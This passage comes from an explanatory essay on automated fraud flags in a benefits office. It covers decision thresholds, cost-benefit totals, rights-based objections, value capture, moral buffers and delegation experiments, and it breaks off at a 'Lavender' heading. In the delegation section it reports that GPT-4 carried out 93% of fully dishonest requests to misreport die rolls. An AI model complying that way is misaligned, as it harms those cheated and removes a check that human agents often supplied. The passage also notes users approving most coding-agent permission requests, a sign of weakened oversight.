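With C1 = 4 and C2 = 1, the office wants officials to suspend payments only when the chance of fraud is above 0.8. If D = 3, the official's threshold falls to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. An official who puts the chance of fraud at 60% will therefore suspend the payment, although by the office's values they should not. If the system instead recommended payment, and an official who wrongly suspended it faced the same extra penalty, the threshold would rise to (4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.875. In both cases the threshold shifts even if the official estimates the risk accurately.

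This extra cost can make a recommendation worse than none. Suppose 27 of 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, and the official has already read everything the system used, so the flags add no information. The official can tell from the files that 30 of the claims each have a 70% chance of being fraudulent. Those 30 include 21 of the frauds, and the other 70 claims include 6. With no recommendation, the official clears all 100 claims and misses 27 frauds, at a cost of 27. With a recommendation to suspend and D = 3, the official stops payment on the 30 riskier claims. Nine of those claimants are honest, which costs 9 × 4 = 36, and the 6 missed frauds bring the total to 42.

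The distortion is greatest when the right decision is unclear. An official who is certain that a claim is honest has no reason to fear the extra penalty for wrongly overriding a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a system should less often give the recommendation that people are afraid to override, and should sometimes give none when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information but leaves the official free to use what they know.

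These conclusions depend on two assumptions in the main version of the model. The first is that people would combine their evidence with the system's correctly if there were no penalty for ignoring its advice. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and such a penalty might have moved people like them closer to the right balance. The second is that, without the penalty, the decision-maker would care about each kind of mistake as much as the organisation does. This was not true of Albright's judges, who faced more blame for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining someone. A recommendation that reduced this blame could bring their decisions closer to what the legislature wanted.

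A benefits office that uses labels or recommendations needs to set the cut-offs according to how bad it considers each kind of error. If it considers suspending an honest claimant four times as bad as missing a fraud, it should recommend suspension only when the probability of fraud is above 80%. Labelling all 670 flagged cases "high risk: suspend" would encourage officials to stop payments when the average probability of fraud is 27%. That would make sense only if missing a fraud were at least 2.7 times as bad as leaving an honest claimant without money.

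## Expected gains and what a total leaves out

A dashboard can also turn the chance of fraud into a sum of money. Suppose each fraud the benefits office detects saves €5,000 and each investigation costs €200. The system flags 670 claims, of which 180 are fraudulent, so the dashboard shows a net gain of:

180 × €5,000 − 670 × €200 = €900,000 − €134,000 = €766,000

That is about €1,143 per flag. The sum leaves out the 490 honest households whose payments stop during the review, even if every figure in it is correct.

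A person may object that this total omits a loss, that it hides who bears the loss, or that some claims should not be included in the sum as losses at all. Each objection needs its own answer, because an office can resolve one without resolving the others.

### A price of zero

Leaving a loss out of a sum has the same effect as including it at a price of zero. If L is the loss to each honest household, the full calculation is:

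net gain = €766,000 − 490 × L

If L is zero, the gain is the €766,000 shown on the dashboard. The gain falls to €521,000 if L is €500 per household, and to zero if L is about €1,563. If L is €3,000, the system does €704,000 more harm than good.

The office will pay the missing money once it clears the claim, so L is the harm of going without it in the meantime. For many households, the harm may be an overdraft charge or an awkward loan from a relative. For a few it could be an eviction, which costs far more than €1,563. The office could estimate the average harm by asking households it has cleared.

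The dashboard's total is a reasonable statement of the office's own budget, but it is misleading as a measure of the system's value to the public. A cost-benefit analysis is meant to count effects on everyone, so it would include the households' losses as well as the investigators' wages.

The €1,563 break-even point comes from comparing the whole system with no system, but the office could also keep the system and continue paying everyone until the review ends. Suppose a review takes a month and a typical monthly payment is €800. The office would pay an extra 180 × €800 = €144,000 to fraudulent claimants but still gain €622,000, and no honest household would be left short of money. Stopping payments during the review is therefore worth only €144,000, which losses of about €294 per honest household would cancel. An office that considered only the €1,563 break-even point would greatly overestimate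 the case for stopping payments.

### Who bears the loss

In the earlier breakdown of the flags, people with irregular earnings made up 10% of claimants but 40% of the honest people whom the system flagged (196 of 490). At €500 per household, the net gain is €521,000. It would be the same if the errors fell evenly and only 49 of the 490 had irregular earnings.

A total also doesn't show how large each loss is, since 490 losses of €500 and 49 losses of €5,000 both come to €245,000. A breakdown by group and by size of loss would show both differences, but would also crowd the screen.

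Economists sometimes adjust the total instead. They give more weight to a euro lost by a poor household than to a euro gained by the treasury, reasoning that the household needs it more. If the weight is three, each €500 loss counts as €1,500 and the net gain shrinks from €521,000 to €31,000. Choosing the weight is another moral judgement, and the result is still a single figure that does not show who lost.

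Another answer is to compensate the losers. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed what is now a traditional defence of cost-benefit analysis, under which a policy is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. The test does not require anyone to pay, but this office could give each of the 490 households €500 and still have €521,000 left. That would remove much of the complaint about distribution, though it would not give a family back a flat it had already lost.

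### Claims that a larger total does not override

Even if the office counts every loss, publishes the breakdown, pays compensation and achieves a net gain, some people would object to stopping a claimant's payment before hearing from the claimant. Their objection is rights-based. It appeals to a person's claim against being treated in a certain way, which a larger total benefit does not by itself override.

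John Rawls gave the best-known argument for taking such claims seriously in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for years of good health, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by total well-being, applies this reasoning to a whole society. But an honest household that goes without rent money gets no later benefit in return, because the savings go to taxpayers. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

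Utilitarians reply that they count every person's loss equally, and that outweighing a claim is different from ignoring it. Most people also add up lives in some cases, such as when a single ambulance can reach either five injured people or one. So the separateness of persons does not prove that totals never matter, but it does mean that whoever imposes a loss on one person must justify it by more than the size of other people's gains.

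Robert Nozick proposed a stricter view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations of rights. An office that followed the latter would deny one claimant a hearing if this freed enough staff time to give hearings to two others, which a side constraint would forbid. Nozick left open whether a constraint gives way when the alternative is a catastrophe. He also opposed tax-funded welfare, so anyone who applies his idea to a benefits office has to base the claimant's right on something else, such as the law that entitles them to the payment.

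Side constraints are hard to apply to decisions that involve risk. Every method of detecting fraud sometimes catches honest people, so a strict right never to lose a payment by mistake would end fraud control altogether. A more defensible procedural right would forbid the office to stop a payment until an official has examined the evidence about that claimant and given them a chance to answer. In the example, respecting this right costs up to €144,000. Someone who believes in the right can want to know that figure and still deny that it determines what the office should do. The office could act on this view by checking that each claimant has had a hearing before anyone looks at a total.

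The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when someone weighs such a claim against money, which they called a taboo trade-off. In an experiment published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the administrator if he spent the money on other needs. They also thought less of an administrator who chose the boy if he had taken a long time to decide. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

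In another of these experiments, participants judged an insurer that charged more in neighbourhoods with a higher risk of fire. Politically liberal participants turned against the policy when they learned that the riskier neighbourhoods were mostly Black. The statistics were still accurate, but these participants now thought it was unacceptable to treat people differently because of them. Some people may object to a fraud score for the same reason, and evidence that the score is accurate would not answer their objection.

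Tetlock's findings describe what people feel without establishing that they are right. The hospital's other needs presumably include other patients, so outrage on behalf of the boy may leave a larger number of unseen people worse off.

The Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s, is the standard example of a taboo trade-off in business, but the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the usual account of it is largely wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (2014) repeats that account, in which Ford put a car prone to explode in rear-end collisions on sale after calculating that this would save $11 per car and lead to 180 deaths from burns. The calculation comes from a memo that Ford wrote for the federal safety regulator about fuel leaks when cars rolled over, and it covered all American cars and light trucks.

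The memo's total included the deaths, pricing each at $200,000, a figure that came from the regulator. Together with injuries and burnt vehicles, this made the benefit of the repair about $49.5 million, against a cost of about $137 million. The benefit would have matched the cost at roughly $690,000 per death. Much of the outrage could therefore be about the price being too low, which a better estimate would fix. But many people would object to weighing deaths against repair costs even at $690,000, and no change in the price would satisfy them.

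### How a total gains authority

Commensuration means expressing different kinds of things on a common scale, such as money. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who made it a subject of study in the 1990s, treat it as an exercise of power as well as a way of thinking, because whoever sets the scale decides which differences count. People can also express what they value by refusing the scale. When the US government planned a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, the Yavapai people who lived there refused to put a price on the land. It mattered to them partly because it was not for sale, so a high price would have misdescribed it as badly as a low one.

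Commensuration, which means putting different things on a common scale, can be done without money. The threshold rule for suspending payments already does this with two kinds of error. Anyone who rejects all such comparisons will find it hard to say how much evidence should be enough to stop a payment.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt these calculations more from weakness than from confidence. French state engineers in the nineteenth century had secure elite status and could rely on their own judgement, whereas the US Army Corps of Engineers faced hostile railways, power companies and rival agencies, and gradually turned cost-benefit analysis into strict rules it could defend in public. In Porter's account, numbers appeal to officials whom outsiders distrust, because a decision that follows from a rule looks less like a personal choice.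 An official who points to €766,000 gets some of this protection. The claimant is also protected, up to a point, because outsiders can check a published sum for errors but can't check a hunch.

Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) similarly argues that automated decisions shift attention towards whatever is easy to quantify, and that this can change what the decision is about. In sentencing, a debate over whether a tool predicts reoffending accurately can displace the question of how much predicted reoffending should affect a sentence. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's 1971 warning that easily measured variables could "dwarf those that are harder to measure". This is a legal argument, not an experimental finding, but it fits the evidence on quantification fixation and the extra weight that Green and Chen's participants gave to risk when they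 saw a score.

Over time, a number may change what people want. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who would not go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when their fitness trackers showed they had not reached the day's target. He suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than friends or music. Nguyen says value capture occurs when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually quantified version of those values, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. His other examples include school rankings, grade averages and academic citation counts.

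Suppose an official joins the benefits office to help people get the money they need and to stop others from stealing it. Every month, a manager praises the team with the highest net gain. After a few years, the official may feel that a month with a high total was a good month, without asking whether it was good for claimants. This would be value capture, which differs from quantification fixation because it changes the standard the official uses to judge all choices rather than distorting a particular one.

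Besides objecting that a metric may be poor, Nguyen argues that people normally adjust their values in the light of experience, and that in value capture they leave this work to an institution and take their values "off the rack". A benefits office might reply that it does not want each official to work out their own values, because claimants in the same position should get the same treatment. That is a fair reason for common rules, but it does not show that the rules should pursue net gain. Nguyen supports his argument with examples but does not measure how often value capture happens. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reports that he has since published a book on the subject, *The Score*.

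### The case for counting

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw US federal regulation from 2009 to 2012, is the most prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) and earlier work, he argues that people who decide without numbers focus on the danger that comes most easily to mind and overlook side effects. A minister who has just read about a gang of benefit fraudsters may demand that the office stop payments on suspicion. With a full analysis, the minister would also have to consider the 490 honest households. On this view, the €766,000 total is faulty because it leaves too much out, and the calculation that showed this was itself a cost-benefit analysis.

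In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein also recommends break-even analysis for values that are hard to price. This means working out how large an unpriced effect would have to be to change the decision. The €1,563 and €294 figures are break-even values of this kind. With the second, a decision-maker has to judge only whether avoiding a month of fear about the rent is worth more than €294, not set an exact price on it.

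This method has helped people whose interests are hard to price. In 2010, the US Department of Justice considered rules on accessible toilets. The rules' measured benefits fell short of their costs, so a total alone would have counted against them. The department calculated that the rules would still be justified if wheelchair users valued the added safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at a few cents per visit.

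Break-even analysis still assumes that some amount of savings would justify denying a hearing, so it cannot satisfy someone who thinks the claimant has a right to one whatever the savings. Both sides can still use it to see how much money is at stake. If hearings cost €144,000 a year, the two sides may settle the question quickly, and an office that claimed it could not afford them would have to explain why.

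Numbers can also reveal an injustice that no individual case would show. In the 1980s, David Baldus and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 murder cases in the US state of Georgia. After allowing for many other features of the cases, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. Similarly, an official at the benefits office who wrongly upholds a flag against someone with irregular earnings sees one doubtful file. Only a count across thousands of claims shows that such people are six times as likely to face a false accusation.

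The Georgia figures also show that statistics can establish that a group has a grievance without enabling a member of the group to prove that the injustice happened to them. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the figures did not prove discrimination in the case of Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer.

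Sunstein and the law professor Orly Lobel, both of whom Solove and Matsumi quote, extend the case for numbers to algorithms. Sunstein argues that well-built algorithms can reduce "noise", the unwanted variation that makes one official lenient and another harsh. Lobel thinks AI can detect discrimination early. Solove and Matsumi answer that inconsistency has some value when people are biased, because a biased algorithm applies its bias to everyone, while the prejudices of many officials partly vary. That variation may reduce the harm to a group, but it makes each claimant's income depend on which official handles the file. A consistent bias is also easier to find and correct if somebody looks for it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a particular office will audit its system.

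### Scores for rights

If a dashboard has no column for rights, the obvious remedy is to add one. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose scoring decisions for rights, fairness, transparency and other values as well as for public benefit, and apply the method to risk tools used in bail and parole.

In the formula, a decision that respects rights scores 1, while one that violates them gets the symbol ∅, meaning unacceptable. A ∅ in the rights column makes the overall score ∅, however large the benefit. If the violation counted as −5 instead, a parole decision with a public benefit of 10 would total 5 and look worthwhile. The formula thus works like one of Nozick's side constraints, and it shows that a scoring system need not always trade one value against another.

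People still have to decide when to enter the symbol, a moral question that the scoring system can record but does not help to answer. Waters and colleagues put a question mark in the rights column for every bail or parole decision that a tool makes or informs, because they consider it unsettled how far automated predictions may legitimately affect such decisions. The answer also depends on what information the tool uses. A prediction based on the amount of crime near someone's home may violate their rights even if it is accurate.

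The fairness column shows how much can depend on a cut-off, because any system that scores below 0.8 also gets ∅. Waters and colleagues rate every system in their comparison, including judges who use no tool, at 0.75, plus or minus 0.25. All of them are therefore unacceptable at the central estimate but acceptable at the top of the range. The researchers say the scores reflect their own reading of limited evidence, so the example demonstrates the method and should not be used to rank courts and tools.

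They also estimate that public benefit would be slightly higher if judges always followed the tools, but note that some decisions to go against a tool's advice seem to protect people's rights. A dashboard that showed only public benefit would record those decisions as losses.

The framework allows averages as well as scores for single decisions, and an average could bring back the problem that ∅ was meant to solve. Suppose the benefits office reports that it gave a hearing to 98% of the 670 claimants it flagged. About 13 had no hearing, but with such a high percentage a manager might accept this for the sake of speed. The measure could also lead to value capture, with officials ticking "claimant contacted" after one unanswered telephone call. Waters and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics are often only proxies for richer values. A list of the 13 names would be more useful to the office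 than the percentage, because staff could telephone those claimants.

### Does calculation change moral conduct?

Some psychologists have suggested that calculating makes people less moral, whatever the numbers describe. *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset* (Wang, Zhong and Murnighan, 2014) tested this in five experiments. In one, students read either a tutorial on calculating the value of investments or a short history of the industrial revolution. Each then received $10 and could share any part of it with an anonymous stranger. Those who had done the calculations were more than three times as likely to keep all of it, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In another experiment, participants could earn more by lying to a second player, and those who had calculated lied twice as often.

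A lesson about investments might encourage selfishness because it is about money, so the researchers also used ordinary maths problems from a university entrance test and got a similar result. Zhong said in a release from the Rotman School of Management, where he teaches, that calculation had this effect whether or not it involved money. Participants who looked at family photographs beforehand were slightly less selfish, but the difference could have been due to chance.

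There is good reason to be cautious about these results, partly because no direct replication seems to have been published. FORRT's public database of replications lists 16 studies from the same journal, *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, but not the 2014 experiments. Five of the 16 replicated, eight failed and three had mixed results. The failures include a study of cheating and one of self-interested, unethical behaviour. Researchers do not choose studies to replicate at random, so these 16 may not be typical of the journal.

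The method also resembles social priming, in which a brief task is supposed to influence behaviour in an unrelated one. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, reviewed 70 close replications. In 94% of them the effect was smaller than in the original study, and only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Results like a threefold difference after a few maths problems often shrink in replications.

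In the nearest thing to a follow-up, *Why Prioritize Personal Gain Over Principles?*, a different team (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 298 people in China one of two writing tasks. One group read about the habit of calculating the value of relationships and wrote a paragraph supporting it, while the other wrote about the city of Hangzhou. Everyone then imagined struggling to hear from the back row of a training course. In this scenario, an organiser offered to swap their seat with that of a colleague at the front, who would then struggle to hear. On a seven-point scale that combined willingness to accept the help with gratitude for it and similar reactions, the first group averaged 5.02 and the Hangzhou group 4.22.

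This does not replicate the 2014 result, because participants did no arithmetic. Participants who have just written in favour of a calculating attitude may then express one to be consistent, or because they have guessed what the researchers expect. The researchers warn that the two writing tasks differed in more than calculation. In their two questionnaire studies, people who described themselves as more calculating were also more accepting of a manager who put money or status before ethics, but these correlations cannot show which attitude came first.

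Even if the effect is real, it concerns people who gain from their own selfishness, whereas a benefits official does not keep the €766,000. For dashboards, it matters whether a total makes officials care less about treating a claimant wrongly or only makes them care more about the overall result. Either change would lead to more suspended payments, so we could not determine which had occurred by counting decisions.

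Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*, used a method that can. They gave 102 people scrambled sentences to rearrange, some of which brought money to mind, followed by 20 moral dilemmas about harming someone. In some dilemmas of this type the harm leads to a better overall outcome, and in others it does not. Comparing the two gives separate measures of concern for outcomes (U) and refusal to do harm (D):

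U = share of harms rejected when the outcome is worse − share rejected when the outcome is better

D = share of harms rejected when the outcome is better ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose one person rejects 90% of the harms that make things worse overall and 60% of those that make things better. Their U is 0.30 and their D is 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86. A second person also rejects 90% of the harms that make things worse, but only 50% of those that make things better. Their U is 0.40 and their D is 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83. The second person accepts more harm almost entirely because they care more about outcomes (U), since their objection to doing harm (D) is only slightly weaker.

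Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which thoughts of money increased concern for outcomes but did not reliably change the refusal to do harm. With only 102 participants, they could have missed a modest change, and their method is another form of priming. In a separate questionnaire study of 488 people, those who loved money more were less reluctant to do harm, but that is a difference between people and not an effect of anything they saw.

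No published experiment appears to have varied whether officials saw an expected-gain total and measured how much attention they paid to claimants' rights. The closest studies tested other things. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* reports that people chose the option with the best total more often when it reduced harm than when it increased benefits. This suggests that a screen showing "€766,000 gained" might have less influence than one showing "€766,000 of losses prevented", but the experiments varied the outcomes themselves, not how they were described. Belmi and Pfeffer (2015), in *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, examined a calculative mindset in organisations, but they studied whether people feel obliged to return favours.

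The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give caseworkers identical files and randomly assign them to see no total, the €766,000 total alone, or that total with the number of honest households affected. In some files, the office would have stopped the payment without notifying the claimant. The researchers would record how often caseworkers noticed the missing notification and how often those who noticed it restored the payment. If caseworkers who saw the total noticed less often, the total would be drawing their attention away from claimants' rights. If they noticed just as often but restored fewer payments, they would be recognising the right to be notified but giving it less weight, and an on-screen reminder would probably do little to help.

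## Responsibility and time when people approve recommendations

When an automated system recommends stopping a family's payment, an official at the benefits office can approve it with one click on "Accept". Because the official could have refused, the office can say that a person made the decision. The official may think they only passed on the system's decision. They may also have had no time to form their own view, with hundreds of other recommendations waiting.

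### The moral buffer

A moral buffer is the psychological distance that an interface or an automated recommendation can create between people and the harm they authorise. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, raised this problem in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which concerns weapons that need little human control after launch. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) extends the argument to hospitals and other settings. Moral disengagement, an older term in psychology, refers to the ways people silence their conscience to do something wrong. A moral buffer comes instead from the equipment or the procedure, so it can affect someone who has no wish to escape responsibility.

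Cummings puts most weight on remoteness. An operator can fire a missile from 1,000 miles away and see the target only on a screen that looks like a video game. Her main evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person painful electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused to go on when they could see the person, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight and contact. In Milgram's own figures, 70% refused when they had to hold the person's hand on a shock plate, and 60% refused when he was only in the same room, which is still much higher than 35%. A dashboard that identifies claimants by case number, with a button marked "Resolve", puts a similar distance between them and the person approving the recommendations.

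Cummings also blames systems that act on their own authority and give users little feedback, a combination known as low observability. Airline pilots who work with such systems ask questions like "Why did it do that?", as if the autopilot had intentions. In interviews with 29 computer science students, other researchers found that even people who understood computers held the machines partly responsible for errors. Cummings infers that users who see a system as an agent may hand it some of their own responsibility.

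One of her examples is a program for planning military missions whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog could make planning lethal attacks feel like a game, but offers no evidence that it changed anyone's decisions.

A system can also become a buffer between people and responsibility for their decisions because it is usually right. APACHE, a scoring system for intensive care, helps doctors judge when further treatment would be futile. It predicts outcomes better for groups than for individuals, and its designers recommended it only for consultation. Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to treat its score as the default and tell themselves that the computer had made the decision to end life support. She does not describe a hospital where this happened.

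Two of Cummings's military cases are better evidence of the harm from poor information and short deadlines than of automation making people feel less responsible. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards their ship. It was climbing, but the display didn't show the rate of change in altitude, so the crew had to work it out during combat. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The system gave operators ten seconds to veto an engagement. Cummings accepts that the displays were badly designed but sees a deeper problem of responsibility. However, people who believe an aircraft is attacking them can make a fatal mistake without feeling any less responsible for it.

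### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, its operator may get more of the blame than they deserve, given how little control they had over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, and operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was plenty. They switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident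 and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on human error.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them and missed the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do. Her objection also applies to another accident she discusses, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But both were at fault. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had done too little about the inattention that comes with monitoring a car that usually drives itself.

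An official may feel, when clicking "Accept", that the system has made the decision, then learn after a complaint that theirs is the only name on the record. Judges in Kentucky appeared to treat a recommendation as protection against blame. Officials who expect similar protection could be wrong, particularly if their employer presents human review as its main safeguard.

### One available action

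In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system's design changes how responsible its supervisors feel. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until something went wrong, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

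Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups, which had two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. The other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. Everyone could reject the AI's choice, but participants with one action did so on only 22 of about 700 flights.

Participants were also faster and more accurate when the AI left them a single option, since it always kept the correct action available whenever there was one. Narrowing six options to two did not measurably improve accuracy, so in this experiment the AI's restrictions improved safety only when they left people with no real choice.

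A moral buffer would make people feel less responsible than they were, and the lower ratings are not clear evidence of that. Participants with one option had less control. Those with more options had also made more mistakes on earlier flights, so they had more to feel responsible for by the time they answered the questions. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the final flight, so any extra responsibility that people with six options felt for it would have been illusory.

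Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but warn against choices that exist only for show. For example, a benefits office could make its officials feel responsible by adding a second button that they never have good reason to press. The button would give claimants no more protection, and officials would feel to blame for decisions the system had effectively made.

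### Setting a goal and leaving the method open

People can also distance themselves from a harmful act by never stating it explicitly. In experiments from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

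The first experiment had 597 participants. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a machine. Some of these wrote explicit rules that fixed the number to report for each roll. Others chose one of three sets of training examples, which showed honest reporting, occasional cheating or constant sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for them were almost the same:

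| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through training examples | About 50% |
| Through the goal dial | About 15% |

According to the researchers, people are reluctant to cheat because they do not like to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" cannot avoid seeing that they are cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can have the machine misreport the roll without specifying how.

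The 15% probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Some who picked a middle position may have seen it as a sensible compromise rather than partial cheating. But random choice doesn't explain how many people chose maximum profit. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who used the dial dishonestly cheated as much as they could. That is at least a quarter of everyone who used the dial, compared with the one in seven expected from random choice.

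Using a machine did not by itself produce this much cheating. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a human agent and for an AI. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those for the human and those for the AI. The vagueness of the dial therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives the instruction.

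Using a machine made a larger difference to how often the instructions were carried out. Human agents complied with 42% of the fully dishonest requests, even though they could earn a bonus for obeying, while GPT-4, an older language model, complied with 93%. An organisation that replaces staff with software may lose people who would have refused dishonest requests.

These participants gave orders in advance and kept the profit, so they resemble a manager at the benefits office more than an official who reviews flags. Few managers would write a rule to stop payments to honest households if this saves money, but a manager who moves a setting from "accuracy" towards "savings" could produce the same result without having to think of it that way.

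### Handing over a moral choice

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied delegation without a profit motive. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they asked 800 people, mostly students, to choose between two real donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate. Depending on their group, the delegate was either an AI or another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the delegate's choice.

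A second study repeated the choice with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States. Half of them knew that no donation would follow.

| | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to another person |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second study, overall | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people made the decision themselves, but they were more willing to delegate it to an AI than to another person. This is surprising because earlier surveys found that people disapprove of machines making moral decisions. When the decision had real consequences, people were more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to another person. People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who did not, and the reduction was 0.24 points larger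 when the delegate was an AI.

Hüholt and Szech interpret this as shifting responsibility, but the reasons people gave in the first study only partly support that interpretation. In that study, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 delegated to a person. Similar numbers in each group said they wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 for the AI and 12 for a person. Most of the difference between the groups came from people who expected a better decision, a reason given by 30 of those who chose the AI and only one of those who chose a person.

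That belief could itself be an excuse. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate to a person rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had told participants nothing about how good the AI was, so they could believe what suited them. The effect is small, though, and people may instead think harder about an AI's abilities when the outcome matters.

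Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for that person requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the machine's answer is right. A claimant might reply that they would rather have a correct decision from a machine than a wrong one from a person who took it seriously. But if Susienka is right, a human signature has little value in itself, because an official who approves a flag without thinking about the claimant has not borne the moral weight of the decision either.

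### When review becomes routine

Even an official who feels fully responsible needs time to check a recommendation. Suppose two officials have one week, 70 working hours between them, to clear the 670 flags, which is just over six minutes per flag. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, they can read 210 files and must approve or reject the other 460 from the dashboard. If they accept the system's recommendation on all 460, and honest claimants are as common among those as among all the flags, about 336 honest claimants lose their payments without anyone having read their files, though the records will show a human decision in every case.

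Pathologists relied more on an AI's estimate when they had a ten-second countdown, so time pressure can change even a careful expert's judgement. People who review many recommendations can also miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. A more accurate system can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

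Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, create a lot of approval work. Many of them ask the user for permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve more than nine in ten of these requests.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were harmful. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful, a careful user who catches eight and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.2%, while a user who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. In the benefits office, where only 27% of flags are right, an approval rate of 90% would prove that review had failed. For a coding agent that seldom makes a harmful request, the same rate could come from good reviewers or from people who approve without reading.

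Some companies add a more senior reviewer. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This adds expertise, but it also means a smaller group must review the growing output of many people and their agents. The article also cites an eight-month study of a US technology company in which generative AI increased productivity but led to fatigue and weaker decisions.

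The same article describes cognitive surrender, a term that two academics at the Wharton business school introduced in February 2026. It occurs when a person gives up control of their own thinking and "adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Someone behind a moral buffer thinks the machine decided, whereas someone who has surrendered may sincerely believe the judgement was theirs. Asking officials whether they feel responsible could therefore reveal a moral buffer but would probably miss cognitive surrender. Cognitive surrender is also broader than weak automation bias, in which people fail to check contrary evidence, because it can occur even when there is no contrary evidence to check.

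### Lavender

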